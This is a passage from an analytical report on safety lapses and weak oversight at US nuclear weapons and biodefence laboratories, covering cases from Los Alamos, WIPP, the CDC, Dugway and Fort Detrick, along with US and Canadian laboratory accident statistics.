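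Los Alamos began considering remote-controlled equipment after the first death, but stopped doing the experiments by hand only after the second. It halted the work, and its staff then ran the experiments from a distance. Oak Ridge and later Hanford, two other sites in the bomb programme, put theirs in shielded cells. Distance and shielding are a much stronger remedy than a rule about spacers because they protect people even if someone repeats the mistake.

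### Why Los Alamos stopped its plutonium work in 2013

Los Alamos now does its plutonium work in its PF-4 building, where staff can make pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. Written limits set how much plutonium may sit in one place and how far apart the pieces must be. According to Science Friday, technicians put eight plutonium rods side by side on a table in August 2011 to photograph them. Staff separated the rods before a chain reaction could start.

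The Center for Public Integrity, an American non-profit newsroom, later spent a year investigating the laboratory. Its article *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* counted more than 40 reports between 2005 and 2016 that criticised the laboratory's criticality safety. The critics included government overseers, outside experts and the laboratory's own staff. An internal Energy Department report on the photograph concluded that staff had become "de-sensitized" to the risk of a serious accident, which is close to what Vaughan meant by the normalisation of deviance.

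The Center for Public Integrity says the laboratory kept the 2011 event quiet, and that only a few sparse documents about it were easy to find. But the people who could have fixed the problems had the reports, so secrecy cannot explain why the problems lasted.

Inspectors and officials in Washington pressed the laboratory to stop work. In spring 2013, Safety Board staff found nuclear material stored in a workstation in violation of criticality rules. In another case, workers had mistakenly switched two containers and put too much material in one part of a vault. The laboratory paused work in the room where the problems occurred, according to the Los Alamos Study Group, a local organisation that opposes weapons production there.

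The Los Alamos Study Group cites Safety Board figures of 16 criticality infractions in 2011, 15 in 2012 and 15 in the first six months of 2013, which it calls a drastic rise. The monthly rate roughly doubled, but closer attention from inspectors could account for some of that. Closer attention is less likely to explain the criticisms of the laboratory's response, which were that internal assessments failed to find and fix problems and that corrective actions were vague.

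Neile Miller was then acting head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for warheads. The Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* reports that she telephoned Los Alamos director Charles McMillan and recommended that he shut down plutonium operations immediately. McMillan paused work at the laboratory's plutonium facility, PF-4, on 27 June 2013, a month after a Safety Board review of its criticality programme, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Excellence Unfulfilled at the LANL's Plutonium Facility* (2013).

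The laboratory restarted the work in stages, and some of it remained halted into 2016, partly because many of its criticality engineers had left and these specialists take years to train. In early 2017 the Safety Board said that Los Alamos needed 27 fully qualified criticality engineers and had 10, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. *Scrutiny intensifies over safety at US nuclear weapons lab* (Bryan, 2017) reported an internal memo in which laboratory officials criticised the laboratory's critics and told employees that the facility was safe.

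The contractor's incentives explain the slow response better than deadline pressure does, since no deadline lay behind the photograph. The Arms Control Association's *Safety at Nuclear Sites Scrutinized* reports that the government imposed relatively small penalties on the companies running its weapons sites. A fine that costs less than the repair gives a manager little reason to stop work. The long halt did far more harm than such fines because it delayed warhead work the government wanted.

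### The drum that burst at the waste repository

The US Department of Energy (DOE) buries plutonium-contaminated waste from weapons work deep in a salt bed at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico. At 11:14 p.m. on 14 February 2014, a drum underground released plutonium and americium, some of which reached the open air (DOE, *Operating Experience Summary*, 2015). Staff at Los Alamos had packed the drum two months earlier.

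The department's accident board traced the release to a series of failures. The drum held nitrate salts left over from plutonium processing, which can react with organic matter. In 2012 technical staff at Los Alamos had recommended mixing such salts with a mineral absorbent. But the packing line's written procedure called for an organic absorbent, and workers used a wheat-based cat litter. Reviewers failed to catch the change. Some workers raised concerns about the waste, but the board found that managers had failed to resolve them, missing a chance to stop the drums before they left. The mixture slowly heated inside the drum until the lid gave way.

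Further failures at WIPP made the accident worse. East Idaho News' *Federal Investigators Issue Report on Radiation Leak at US Waste Dump* quotes the board's finding of a "failure to fully understand, characterize, and control the radiological hazard", along with poor maintenance and management. According to a BTW Media summary, an alarm switched the ventilation to filters, but leaking dampers let some contaminated air bypass them, and the emergency response was late.

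Tests found low-level exposure in 21 workers. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed the measurements and saw no public health concern. The repository did not resume burying waste until January 2017, almost three years later. The department expected the recovery to cost about half a billion dollars. In 2016, the Los Angeles Times put the long-term cost at more than $2 billion, mostly because the site would have to stay open for years longer than planned.

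Los Alamos packed waste that could react, which violated the conditions under which New Mexico and the repository accepted drums. The state fined the department $54 million over the two sites. Secrecy played no obvious part, since the waste was old and its chemistry was well known, but schedule pressure may have contributed. After a wildfire came close to the laboratory in 2011, the department promised New Mexico that it would remove thousands of drums from the mesa by the end of June 2014. That promise gave managers a reason to be impatient with procedural questions, although the deadline was for cleanup and had nothing to do with a military rival.

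A senior Energy Department official appointed the accident board, according to the front matter of DOE's *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2014), so the board was not an independent overseer in the sense used here. The Brezhnev commission on the Nedelin disaster had much the same relationship to its government. But the board published two long reports, and in the second it called the release preventable and blamed both contractor and federal staff, according to World Nuclear News' *Procedural errors led to WIPP release, say investigators* (2015). The department also commissioned a separate technical review of the drum. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *DOE releases Investigation of Incident at WIPP by Technical Assessment Team* notes that scientists from several national laboratories led the review, and that Los Alamos was not listed among them.

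### Who is at fault when a contractor runs the laboratory

Companies or universities manage nearly all of the Energy Department's laboratories. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, names one energy laboratory that the department manages directly. The staff who spaced the rods wrongly and those who wrote the bad packing procedure worked for Los Alamos National Security, a for-profit partnership that ran Los Alamos from 2006 to 2018 and included the University of California and the engineering company Bechtel.

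The profit motive may have made things worse at Los Alamos after 2006, but it cannot account for the whole record. Slotin and Daghlian died when a university ran the laboratory without seeking a profit, and the same university was in charge in 2004, when the director stopped most of the laboratory's work over safety and security lapses. This history gives only weak support to the defence that the later accidents were a private company's and that the state responded as an owner should. After the WIPP release, the NNSA did withhold about 90% of the company's potential fee for the year, and it later put the contract out to competition.

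The government shares the blame because it chose the contractor, set the mission and wrote the safety rules. Its officials also worked on site and received many of the critical reports. The body that could have ordered a shutdown at PF-4 in 2011 was also the customer waiting for the warheads, whereas a commercial reactor would have had a regulator with no interest in the electricity. The mistakes were ordinary industrial ones, so the case against the state is that it regulated its own supplier.

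### What the Safety Board can do

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) adds some outside scrutiny to that arrangement. It has 14 resident inspectors at weapons sites, who produced 249 weekly reports in fiscal year 2025, all of them public (DNFSB 2026). The reports mostly cover small problems, such as a failed alarm or a mislabelled container, so they provide a record of near misses from before an accident, which investigators usually lack.

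According to the trade publication Exchange Monitor, the board cannot stop work, and the energy secretary can reject its formal recommendations but must answer them publicly. The department has rejected some, including a 2019 recommendation on a South Carolina plant that handles tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in warheads.

The best-known finding on safety culture concerns Hanford, in Washington State, where Bechtel was building a plant to turn radioactive waste into glass. An engineer said managers had removed him from the project for raising safety problems. In 2011 the board concluded that the behaviour of federal and contractor managers was discouraging staff from reporting technical concerns, and that this defeated the department's own safety policy. The department accepted the board's recommendation. The department's own inspectors would have found this conclusion awkward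 to reach, because it also criticised the department's managers.

The board is the only federal agency that provides independent safety oversight at these sites, according to GAO. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) describes a past decline in the board's effectiveness, driven largely by bad relations among its members. The board has since fixed most of those problems.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has five seats by law and needs three members for a quorum, which it lost early in 2025 when its former chair, Joyce Connery, retired. Thomas Summers left that October, and Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027, has been the only member since, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). A 2020 law stops most members from staying on after their terms expire. In November 2026 the Arms Control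 Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) reported that the White House had still not nominated enough people to fill the seats.

The staff still inspect and write weekly reports. Before he left, Summers gave senior officials limited powers, including the power to require reports from the department. But The Spokesman-Review, citing GAO, warned in October 2025 that after a year without a quorum the board could give only nonbinding advice. The board's recommendations never bound the department, so the practical loss is that the secretary no longer has to answer them in public.

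The department has also been giving the board less information. According to the board's July report to Congress (DNFSB, 2026), the department explicitly refused eight requests in the first half of 2026, and the board's access problems are the worst in its history. The refused requests included access to a regular NNSA call on safety and operations and to the schedule of upcoming high-hazard experiments in Nevada. The department also cut off weekly summaries from Y-12, the Tennessee plant that handles weapons uranium. At Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and take apart warheads, the board could not finish reviewing the electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives from stray current.

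Officials justified the refusals by saying that some meetings were for NNSA staff and contractors only, that documents were internal drafts, or that the material concerned sites outside the board's remit. In a letter of 29 April, the DNFSB (2026) replied that the law requires "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the board considers necessary, so the department cannot decide what falls within the remit. The quoted wording seems to support its position. However, the board can do little about a refusal except report it to Congress, which stepped in after a similar dispute over a 2018 order. Neugeboren (2026) reported on 23 November that the dispute over the Nevada site was still going on.

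### New rules and the deadline for plutonium pits

During this dispute, the department was rewriting the rules that the board checks against. In March 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued an order easing requirements on construction and staffing at the national laboratories. *DOE eases regulation of national laboratories* (Zhang, 2025) reports that all 17 laboratory directors had proposed ways to improve efficiency, and that senior Democrats in Congress objected that the order weakened oversight of large projects.

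A memo that October set out Project Velocity, a plan to speed up weapons work. The department is reviewing about 80 internal orders under the plan, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE reviewing orders under "Project Velocity" to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026). Wilden's *At Nuclear Deterrence Summit, Lab Directors Frame Regulatory Reform* (2026) reports that the directors of Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia welcomed the chance to cut red tape. Tri-Valley CAREs, a community group near Livermore, objected that people living near the plants would bear the risk.

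The most disputed change concerns "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA, the principle that managers should keep reducing workers' radiation doses even when they are already within the legal limit. In a memo of 9 January 2026, Wright argued that ALARA rests on a flawed estimate of risk and adds needless cost, Facilities Dive reported. He relied on a study by Idaho National Laboratory, one of the department's own laboratories. Critics described the principle as the linchpin of a safety-first culture (Camacho, 2026, *DOE eliminates Eisenhower-era radiation standard to boost nuclear projects*).

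A week after the memo, a department spokesperson said that ALARA standards had not been "removed or modified", according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE denies ditching ALARA; review sought in 2025 executive order*. Both accounts can be true, since a secretary can approve ending a principle before anyone has rewritten the regulations that contain it. The Safety Board had asked to see the memo by 6 January, but the department had not supplied it by late April.

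The department has also secretly rewritten rules for experimental commercial reactors, a separate programme from the weapons laboratories, and shared the new orders with ten companies before the public knew they existed. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) found that officials had cut about two-thirds of the pages and raised the radiation dose to a worker that triggers an accident investigation. President Trump wanted three reactors running by 4 July 2026. The department said the changes would speed up reviews without harming safety, and published the orders after NPR's story and a request under the Freedom of Information Act. Companies benefited from the secrecy, which makes it harder to draw a simple line between a secretive state and an open market.

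For the weapons sites, the department stopped using the system through which its own safety experts and the board's staff commented on draft rules. In August 2026 it published new operating directives. DOE's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) presents them as an answer to more than thirty years of complaints about needless complexity from Congress, GAO and the National Academies. This argument has some force, since the photograph and the burst drum both happened under the old, longer rulebook, and people at Los Alamos broke rules that were clear. But good inspectors matter at least as much under a shorter rulebook, and the department has been shutting them out.

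The time pressure comes largely from plutonium pit production. US law calls for the capacity to make 80 pits a year by 2030, with 30 planned for Los Alamos and 50 for the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, according to Common Dreams' *Don't Pull the Trigger* (2026), an opinion piece against the plan. Both projects are late and over budget. Williams (2026), the head of the NNSA, told Congress that the agency would no longer be "defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on producing weapons "at speed". The Los Alamos Study Group obtained an NNSA memo that lists objectives for the end of 2028.

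Opponents doubt that the hurry is necessary, citing a 2006 study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, that found existing pits should last at least a century. According to *The U.S. government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding, 2026), the NNSA at first withheld even an unclassified summary of a newer JASON study on how plutonium ages, then reversed that decision in the summer of 2026. Outsiders need such studies to judge whether the deadline is worth the added risk.

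The new rules cover some of the same areas as past failures, which is worrying, although nobody has shown that they have caused an accident and some may turn out to be sensible. In August 2025 the acting head of the NNSA set up a team to increase pit production. Its charter covers reducing safety-analysis requirements, streamlining waste policy and re-evaluating criticality controls. Mistakes over waste and criticality closed WIPP and stopped work at PF-4. The Safety Board asked for the team's draft plan by October 2025 and had not received it by July 2026. It was also still waiting for the department's annual figures on criticality safety, which were due on 31 January. The board wrote that the department "often struggles to maintain sufficient expertise" in criticality safety.

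## CDC and US Army biodefense laboratories, known from official investigations

The Federal Select Agent Program, run by the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, can halt a laboratory's work with select agents by suspending its registration, whereas the Safety Board cannot order a nuclear weapons laboratory to stop work.

In 2014 the CDC had to explain several lapses within a few months, and it published its own investigations. Most research at the CDC and the Army's biodefense laboratories is unclassified, and its funders are not racing an enemy, so the lapses suggest that secrecy and mission urgency are not the main causes of laboratory accidents.

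### The anthrax samples of June 2014

In June 2014 a CDC laboratory in Atlanta, which supports about 150 other laboratories that respond to biological emergencies, was testing a faster way to identify dangerous bacteria. On 5 June one of its scientists treated samples of eight select agents, including anthrax, with chemicals meant to kill them, so that colleagues in lower-containment laboratories could analyse what was left. According to the agency's own account, CDC (2014), the scientist had borrowed the method from another CDC laboratory, which had tested it only on bacteria that do not form spores. Anthrax forms spores, which are much harder to kill.

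The laboratory normally passed anthrax DNA samples through a fine filter before they left containment. The scientist knew this but assumed the new samples did not need filtering because the borrowed instructions did not mention it. The scientist and a colleague filtered half of each sample, but only to see whether filtering changed the test results.

The scientist also cut short the check that might have caught the mistake. The other laboratory spread some of each treated sample on a plate and watched for growth for 48 hours. After a telephone conversation about the method, the scientist waited only 24 hours, saw no growth, and began moving samples to the lower-containment laboratories. Even 48 hours might not have been enough, because the damaged bacteria were slow to recover.

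The CDC discovered the problem by luck. The scientist had planned to sterilise the plates and throw them away after the first day, but had trouble opening the steriliser door and put them back in the incubator. On 13 June the second scientist took them out and saw anthrax growing. The investigators acknowledged that nobody would have discovered the problem if the door had opened.

They named the lack of a written plan, approved by senior staff, as the "overriding factor". A reviewer who knew the field could have pointed to a 2012 paper reporting that this kind of treatment did not sterilise anthrax. A reviewer might also have asked why the experiment used a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have worked.

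The CDC at first offered antibiotics to about 75 staff (CIDRAP, *CDC probes anthrax exposure at its research labs*). Its director, Thomas Frieden, later told Congress that the final number was 81 (*Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*). By 30 June the CDC had concluded that only about half of them could have been exposed. None fell ill. Later tests suggested that the lab's inactivation treatment had killed all or nearly all of the bacteria in the samples that left containment.

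The response was clumsy. Staff had followed one another through secure doors without swiping their own cards, so investigators struggled to work out who had been exposed. Nobody was clearly in charge for the first week, and some scientists nearby learned of the incident only when they saw colleagues closing laboratories. But the CDC told the people at risk what they might have inhaled and gave them the right drugs, which the Soviet authorities did not do for many of those downwind of Compound 19. Nobody in Atlanta fell ill, but the danger there was so much smaller that this can't be attributed to the CDC's openness.

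The same laboratory had made a similar mistake in 2006, when it sent anthrax DNA samples to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and a private laboratory. Livermore found live anthrax in them. The CDC laboratory then introduced checks for DNA samples and required its chief scientist to sign off before any were shipped. The 2014 samples contained proteins, so staff did not apply those rules. Frieden told Congress that the CDC had corrected individual incidents over the years, but that "the broader pattern of inadequate laboratory safety was not addressed effectively".

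### A contaminated flu sample and seven weeks of silence

The CDC's leadership learned of another incident while the agency was finishing the anthrax report. On 17 January 2014 a scientist in its influenza laboratories had grown a mild bird-flu virus, H9N2, on the same day as H5N1, a strain that can kill people, and some H5N1 got into the H9N2 culture. CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014) compares the scientist's account with door and freezer records. The procedure the scientist described would have taken at least 90 minutes, but the scientist signed out of the suite 51 minutes after last opening the freezer, including the time for a compulsory shower.

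The scientist admitted rushing to get to a noon meeting. The laboratories were also under pressure to produce data for a February World Health Organization (WHO) meeting on flu vaccines, for which the CDC typically supplies half to three-quarters of the data. This pressure was the closest thing to mission urgency in the CDC's record that year, although the deadline came from a public-health calendar rather than a rival. Without laboratory notes, investigators could not establish exactly how the contamination happened.

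In March the CDC sent some of the culture to a Department of Agriculture poultry laboratory in Georgia. Chickens there died, though H9N2 should not have killed them, and on 23 May the laboratory told the CDC that the sample contained H5N1. The CDC team leader confirmed this the same day but did not tell any superior. The leader reasoned that there was nothing to report because both laboratories had handled the virus in the right containment, so none had escaped.

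Another CDC team was still using the contaminated virus and found out only on 23 June, after noticing odd results and asking about them. The agency's senior leaders heard on 9 July, nearly seven weeks after the team leader knew. Frieden, quoted by PBS, said he could "think of no valid explanation" for the delay.

The investigators partly explained the failure to report. Laboratories were supposed to report the theft, loss or release of a select agent, but the official guidance did not specify whether an unauthorised shipment counted as a release. The investigators also concluded that sound professional judgment should have been enough to prompt a report. No classification rule stopped the team leader from speaking, and nothing suggests a deliberate cover-up. The leader's first worry was that a colleague in Georgia had wasted time and money on a bad sample. Vaughan's "structural secrecy" describes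 this better than official secrecy does.

### Forgotten vials

On 1 July 2014 a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientist clearing out a shared cold room on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus in Maryland found 12 cardboard boxes that weren't his. They held 327 sealed vials, six of them labelled as smallpox virus. By international agreement only two places keep smallpox, the CDC and Vector, the Siberian institute where Ustinov died. Healio (2014) reported that the CDC later grew live virus from two of the vials.

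The labels dated the vials to between 1946 and 1964, according to the FDA's own review (FDA, 2016). The NIH constructed the building in 1968 and transferred the laboratories there to the FDA in 1972. Nobody could say who had made the vials or how they got into the building. Nobody was responsible for the whole room, and the FDA did not make a full inventory when smallpox was declared eradicated in 1980 or when the select agent rules took effect in 2003.

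The scientist told a manager within half an hour, but about five hours passed before anyone called the NIH official responsible for select agents. A senior FDA manager then carried the boxes by hand to another building, against the rules for packing and moving such material. The NIH official secured the vials and contacted the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the CDC that evening. CDC staff destroyed the smallpox in February 2015 while WHO officials watched.

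That August the White House urged every federal agency that worked with infectious agents to search its laboratories, and the CDC had already begun. The CDC reported in *Next Steps* that it had checked about 1,000 rooms and over 8 million samples. In eight discoveries, it found 100 vials of select agents outside the areas registered for them. The agents included the bacteria that cause anthrax, plague and botulism. All the vials were in secure storage, and the CDC found no sign that anyone had been exposed.

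One hundred vials in 8 million is only about one in 80,000, but it is worrying that nobody knew they were there, because nobody can protect or account for a vial that is missing from the records. Department of Agriculture inspectors investigating the June anthrax incident also had to track down missing anthrax containers at the CDC, according to Medical Xpress (2014).

### What the outside advisers found

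The CDC asked a group of outside experts to examine its laboratories, and they visited, interviewed staff and ran a survey. Their report, *Recommendations of the Advisory Committee to the Director Concerning Laboratory Safety* (2015), found that safety was "not currently part of the CDC culture, enterprise-wide" and that many employees saw it as separate from research and public health. Risk assessments were inconsistent or missing, and most safety training was online. Staff working at BSL-3 and BSL-4 were the most likely to answer negatively about how the agency handled accidents.

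Many staff also feared bad consequences for themselves or the agency if they reported an incident. The experts interviewed scientists involved in the H5N1 affair. All of them worried about breaking the select agent rules, which exist largely to keep pathogens away from terrorists, but none mentioned a similar worry about biosafety. The experts concluded that some laboratories were putting security ahead of safety, so security rules can evidently crowd out safety in an open agency too.

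An expert review panel advised the CDC to punish people only for failing to report incidents, and to tell the whole agency about them. It also warned that the CDC "must not see itself as 'special'". According to CIDRAP's *Review panel finds CDC weak on lab safety*, the CDC generally agreed with the recommendations but did not publish the report until March 2015, two months after the panel had finished it. The CDC also pointed out that most of the evidence dated from August and September 2014.

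By then the CDC had made some changes. In July 2014 it banned its BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories from sending out any biological material, and it lifted the ban laboratory by laboratory as each one documented its practices. A new review board had to approve every method for killing a pathogen before samples left high containment. CDC's *OADLSS Report of Progress towards Addressing the Recommendations of The Advisory Committee* (2015) lists later steps, including a permanent head of laboratory safety in the director's office, central funding for safety, a channel for anonymous reports and a trial of outside accreditation in five laboratories.

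On 22 December 2014, after the early reforms, a CDC technician working on the response to the West African Ebola epidemic left the wrong set of tubes for a colleague to process. The two sets looked alike once their coloured caps were off. The colleague did not notice the labels and, in a BSL-2 laboratory, handled material that might have contained live Ebola virus. The colleague stayed well through 21 days of monitoring, and later tests suggested that the samples had probably contained no live virus.

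CDC's *Report on the Potential Exposure to Ebola Virus* (2015) lists the lack of an approved written study plan as one of the two main causes, the same finding investigators had made after the anthrax incident six months earlier. The new board had approved the method for killing the virus, and the staff had followed it. But the fix again covered only part of the problem, because the CDC still did not require anyone to approve a study as a whole. The laboratory had also not fully put some of the new safety requirements into practice. Reporting had improved. A scientist noticed the wrong tubes in the freezer the next day and immediately had the BSL-2 laboratory cleared, and the agency's leaders soon learned of it.

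Government Executive (2016) reported that outside experts who returned later found that morale had suffered, partly because of the public reaction. They wanted the CDC to better explain to the public why it did this work. Their finding suggests that an agency that publishes its mistakes gets more criticism than one that hides them, and that its staff may then decide reporting isn't worth it. Supporters of disclosure seldom mention this drawback.

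### Live anthrax from Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, made a similar mistake with anthrax on a much larger scale. It supplied supposedly killed anthrax to laboratories that developed and checked detection equipment. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland grew live anthrax from one of these samples. The Defense Department disclosed the problem within days, and its investigators found that Dugway had been sending out live spores for about a decade. The department eventually traced samples to nearly 200 laboratories, in every US state and several foreign countries. About thirty people took preventive antibiotics, and nobody fell ill.

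Dugway irradiated its anthrax to kill it, then tested a small part of each batch for live spores. The department's review committee concluded that the dose was sometimes too low for the number of spores, and that the test was not sensitive enough to reveal the problem. When investigators retested batches in Dugway's stores, more than half contained live spores. An Army inquiry published in January 2016 found no single cause, but criticised complacent leadership and faulted a dozen people, including a general who had once commanded the site.

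Ten months before the discovery, the CDC had published its account of the Atlanta incident and promised that its regulators would press registered laboratories to prove that their killing methods worked and to test treated samples before sending them out. In his account of accidents, Sagan treats a mistake that recurs at a site that should have heard the warning as a telling sign. But Dugway was already testing its samples, so its staff could have read the warning and thought it did not apply to them. Years without a reported illness may also have reassured them, much as safe flights reassured the engineers in Vaughan's study.

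Outside recipients discovered the problems with both the Dugway shipments and the contaminated flu sample when they used the material and noticed that it did not behave as expected. Biopreparat's secrecy rules would have made such discoveries difficult. But even though Dugway's customers were free to test what they received, it took about ten years for one of them to catch the mistake.

### Fort Detrick

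The Army's main biodefence institute, the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, is at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The FBI concluded that one of the institute's scientists, Bruce Ivins, had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died in 2008 before any trial. Although the attack was a crime rather than an accident, it exposed how loosely the institute tracked its stocks. In 2009 the institute paused most of its work to count them and found more than 9,000 vials that were not in its records.

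In July 2019 the CDC ordered the institute to stop all work with select agents. A flood in May 2018 had wrecked the steam plant that sterilised its waste water, and the institute had switched to a chemical system. CDC inspectors found problems with the new system and saw that staff did not consistently follow containment procedures. The Army said no dangerous material had escaped. The institute resumed limited work that November and full work in the spring of 2020.

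This is the clearest case of independent oversight of a military laboratory. The CDC is outside the Army's chain of command, and the institute stopped work when the CDC told it to, even though biodefence research was its mission. But the CDC declined to explain its decision, citing national security, and the public learned most of the reasons from the institute. People living near Fort Detrick had to rely on the Army's assurance that nothing had escaped.

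At the end of April 2025, the NIH halted research at another laboratory on the same base, its Integrated Research Facility, where scientists studied Ebola and other dangerous viruses. The Department of Health and Human Services said that personnel problems among contract staff had damaged the facility's safety culture, and did not say when work would resume. As at Los Alamos, a contractor employed the staff, but this time the agency that ran the research stopped it. Stopping work over safety culture before anyone has fallen ill is what the IAEA's advisers wanted, but without a published investigation outsiders can't judge whether the closure was prudent or excessive.

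### Agencies that police themselves

The CDC's position is awkward because its director is responsible for both the agency's laboratories and the officials who regulate such laboratories across the country. If the CDC rules strictly against a university, its own scientists must then meet the same standard. The agency also writes much of the guidance. When the influenza team leader in Atlanta decided that the H5N1 shipment was not reportable, the guidance was ambiguous, and part of it came from another CDC office. Nobody has shown that the CDC left it vague for its own benefit, and the ambiguity affected every registered laboratory.

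Department of Agriculture inspectors examine the CDC's laboratories "to avoid concerns of CDC self-regulation", according to the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). After the anthrax incident, they spent two weeks there and found further problems, including the missing containers. The Center for Public Integrity therefore slightly overstates the problem when it writes that agencies such as the CDC judge their own safety without any independent oversight.

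But the two agencies are partners in one programme, and each depends on the other's cooperation. GAO concluded that the programme is not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversees and had never assessed the risks this creates. The Express Tribune, reporting on the same audit, says that the Department of Agriculture's inspectors examined their own department's laboratories at least three times in 2015, partly because no process existed to prevent it. Overworked inspectors sometimes took on tasks outside their expertise, and one specialist in physical security had to inspect ventilation systems. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) makes 11 recommendations.

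Secrecy about enforcement made the conflict harder to judge. The CDC refused to confirm whether the programme had referred any of the CDC's own laboratories for possible penalties until USA Today won an appeal under freedom of information law, according to The Verge Today's *CDC labs repeatedly violated bioterror pathogen safety guidelines*, a secondhand account of the newspaper's findings. The programme had referred CDC laboratories six times since 2003, including three times for sending improperly killed pathogens to laboratories not approved to receive them. The information concerned past violations, so releasing it seems unlikely to have helped a thief.

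The FDA also struggled to oversee its own laboratories. After the smallpox discovery, it promised unannounced audits of its storage areas. GAO later found that a 2019 reorganisation had placed the head of the agency's laboratory safety office below the directors of the centres whose laboratories the office was meant to check. HSToday reports that the office could not inspect those laboratories unannounced.

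Independence alone would not have prevented all of these lapses. The CDC had no stake in Dugway, yet the Army shipped live anthrax for about ten years while registered with the programme. Catching that mistake required an inspector who knew enough about killing spores to question the test, and an inspector who is independent of the Army and can close a laboratory may still lack that knowledge. After the shipments, GAO looked at how often laboratories failed to kill pathogens they believed dead and found that nobody knew, partly because of how the programme kept its records. It recommended, among other things, that the CDC and the Department of Agriculture agree on what "inactivation" means, and GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* listed that recommendation as still open.

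In 2014 GAO described oversight of these laboratories as fragmented and self-policing, and the problem has not been fixed. In March 2025 members of Congress introduced bills to create an independent board that would approve federal funding for the riskiest life sciences research, according to GAO. In a fiscal year 2026 report, GAO recommended that the Department of Health and Human Services publish key information from its risk reviews of research on dangerous pathogens, including the steps taken to reduce the risk. The department neither agreed nor disagreed.

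## Counts of accidents, and whether government laboratories do worse than others

Laboratories of every kind must report accidents with select agents, so the yearly totals from the Federal Select Agent Program should show whether government laboratories have more accidents than private ones. A release is any escape from the innermost containment or any accident that exposes a worker, which can include a needle prick or an animal bite. In 2024 laboratories reported 273 releases, none of which made anyone ill, as well as nine losses and no thefts.

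Most of these releases had little to do with research. Laboratories outside the register sent in 190 of the 273 reports. These are typically hospital and diagnostic laboratories that find a select agent in a patient's sample, sometimes after staff have already handled it on an open bench. The 230 registered organisations, which keep select agents on purpose, reported the other 83 releases and gave medical checks or treatment to 69 people.

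The programme's report breaks down the registered organisations by owner, but not their releases. It does show how much the owners differ in size and in the work they do. The numbers per organisation below are approximate because they are calculated from rounded percentages.

| Owner | Share of registered organisations | Approvals to handle select agents | Approvals per organisation | Organisations with BSL-4 laboratories |
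|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 13% | 2,763 | 92 | 5 |
| State or local government | 29% | 972 | 15 | 0 |
| University or college | 36% | 3,517 | 42 | 2 |
| Company | 17% | 1,221 | 31 | 0 |
| Private non-profit | 5% | 752 | 65 | 1 |

Federal laboratories would probably have the most releases per site even if their staff were as careful as everyone else's, because they are much larger. They also do most of the work at the highest containment level, and no company does any. A fair comparison would use releases per person or, better, per hour of work with the same agent, but the programme doesn't publish either.

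### Canada's figures by sector

Canada comes closer to a real comparison. Its licensed laboratories must report every exposure to a regulated pathogen, and Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, give rates by sector. These are the average yearly numbers of confirmed exposures per 1,000 licences from 2016 to 2023:

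| Sector | Exposures per 1,000 licences |
|---|---|
| Public health (government) | 165.3 |
| Veterinary and animal health (government) | 123.7 |
| Academic | 106.9 |
| Hospital | 106.5 |
| Private industry | 11.5 |
| Environmental health (government) | 10.5 |

At face value, government public-health laboratories had about 14 times the accident rate of private ones. But government environmental-health laboratories had the lowest rate of all, so government ownership alone can't explain the gap.

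The kind of work explains some of it. Public-health and hospital laboratories test samples from sick people and often don't know what is in them. In *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026), the bacterium *Brucella melitensis*, which infects people easily when they breathe it in, accounts for 39.5% of the people exposed in public-health laboratories and 34.1% of those exposed in hospitals. Inexperience is not a good explanation, because the exposed public-health staff had worked in laboratories for nearly 14 years on average, longer than those in any other sector.

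A licence is also a poor measure of how much work a laboratory does. It might cover a start-up with five staff or a large provincial laboratory, and the Canadian register doesn't record workforce size. There are few public-health licences, so a handful of incidents can change their incident rate substantially.

Companies may also report less. Their exposure incidents in 2024 involved four people on average, compared with two in public health, as we would expect if firms reported only the accidents that several people had witnessed. Tran and colleagues suggest instead that more people were working nearby. The record from 2016 to 2024 is ambiguous. Roughly 35% of the people exposed in private laboratories were in incidents of moderate severity, about twice the share across all sectors, which could mean that firms left out the trivial ones. Yet the most common rating in private laboratories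 was still "negligible". Private firms may instead be safer at the repetitive, standardised testing that many of them do. According to the 2026 paper, nobody can determine how much under-reporting there is in each sector.

### Lists compiled from the public record

Beyond these registers, researchers have to gather cases from journal articles, news reports and released documents. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, list 71 incidents, including attacks as well as accidents, involving pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar precautions. Their search was not systematic, and they regard the total as a lower bound. A 2019 review of medical papers had found only three of the 71.

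The list depends heavily on which countries disclose their accidents. More than three-quarters of the entries from 2002 onwards are American, largely because the US register began in 2003 and campaigners obtained further reports under freedom of information law. Russia has far fewer entries. They include Sverdlovsk and a 1990 Marburg infection at Koltsovo, where Vector is based, but not Nikolai Ustinov's death in 1988.

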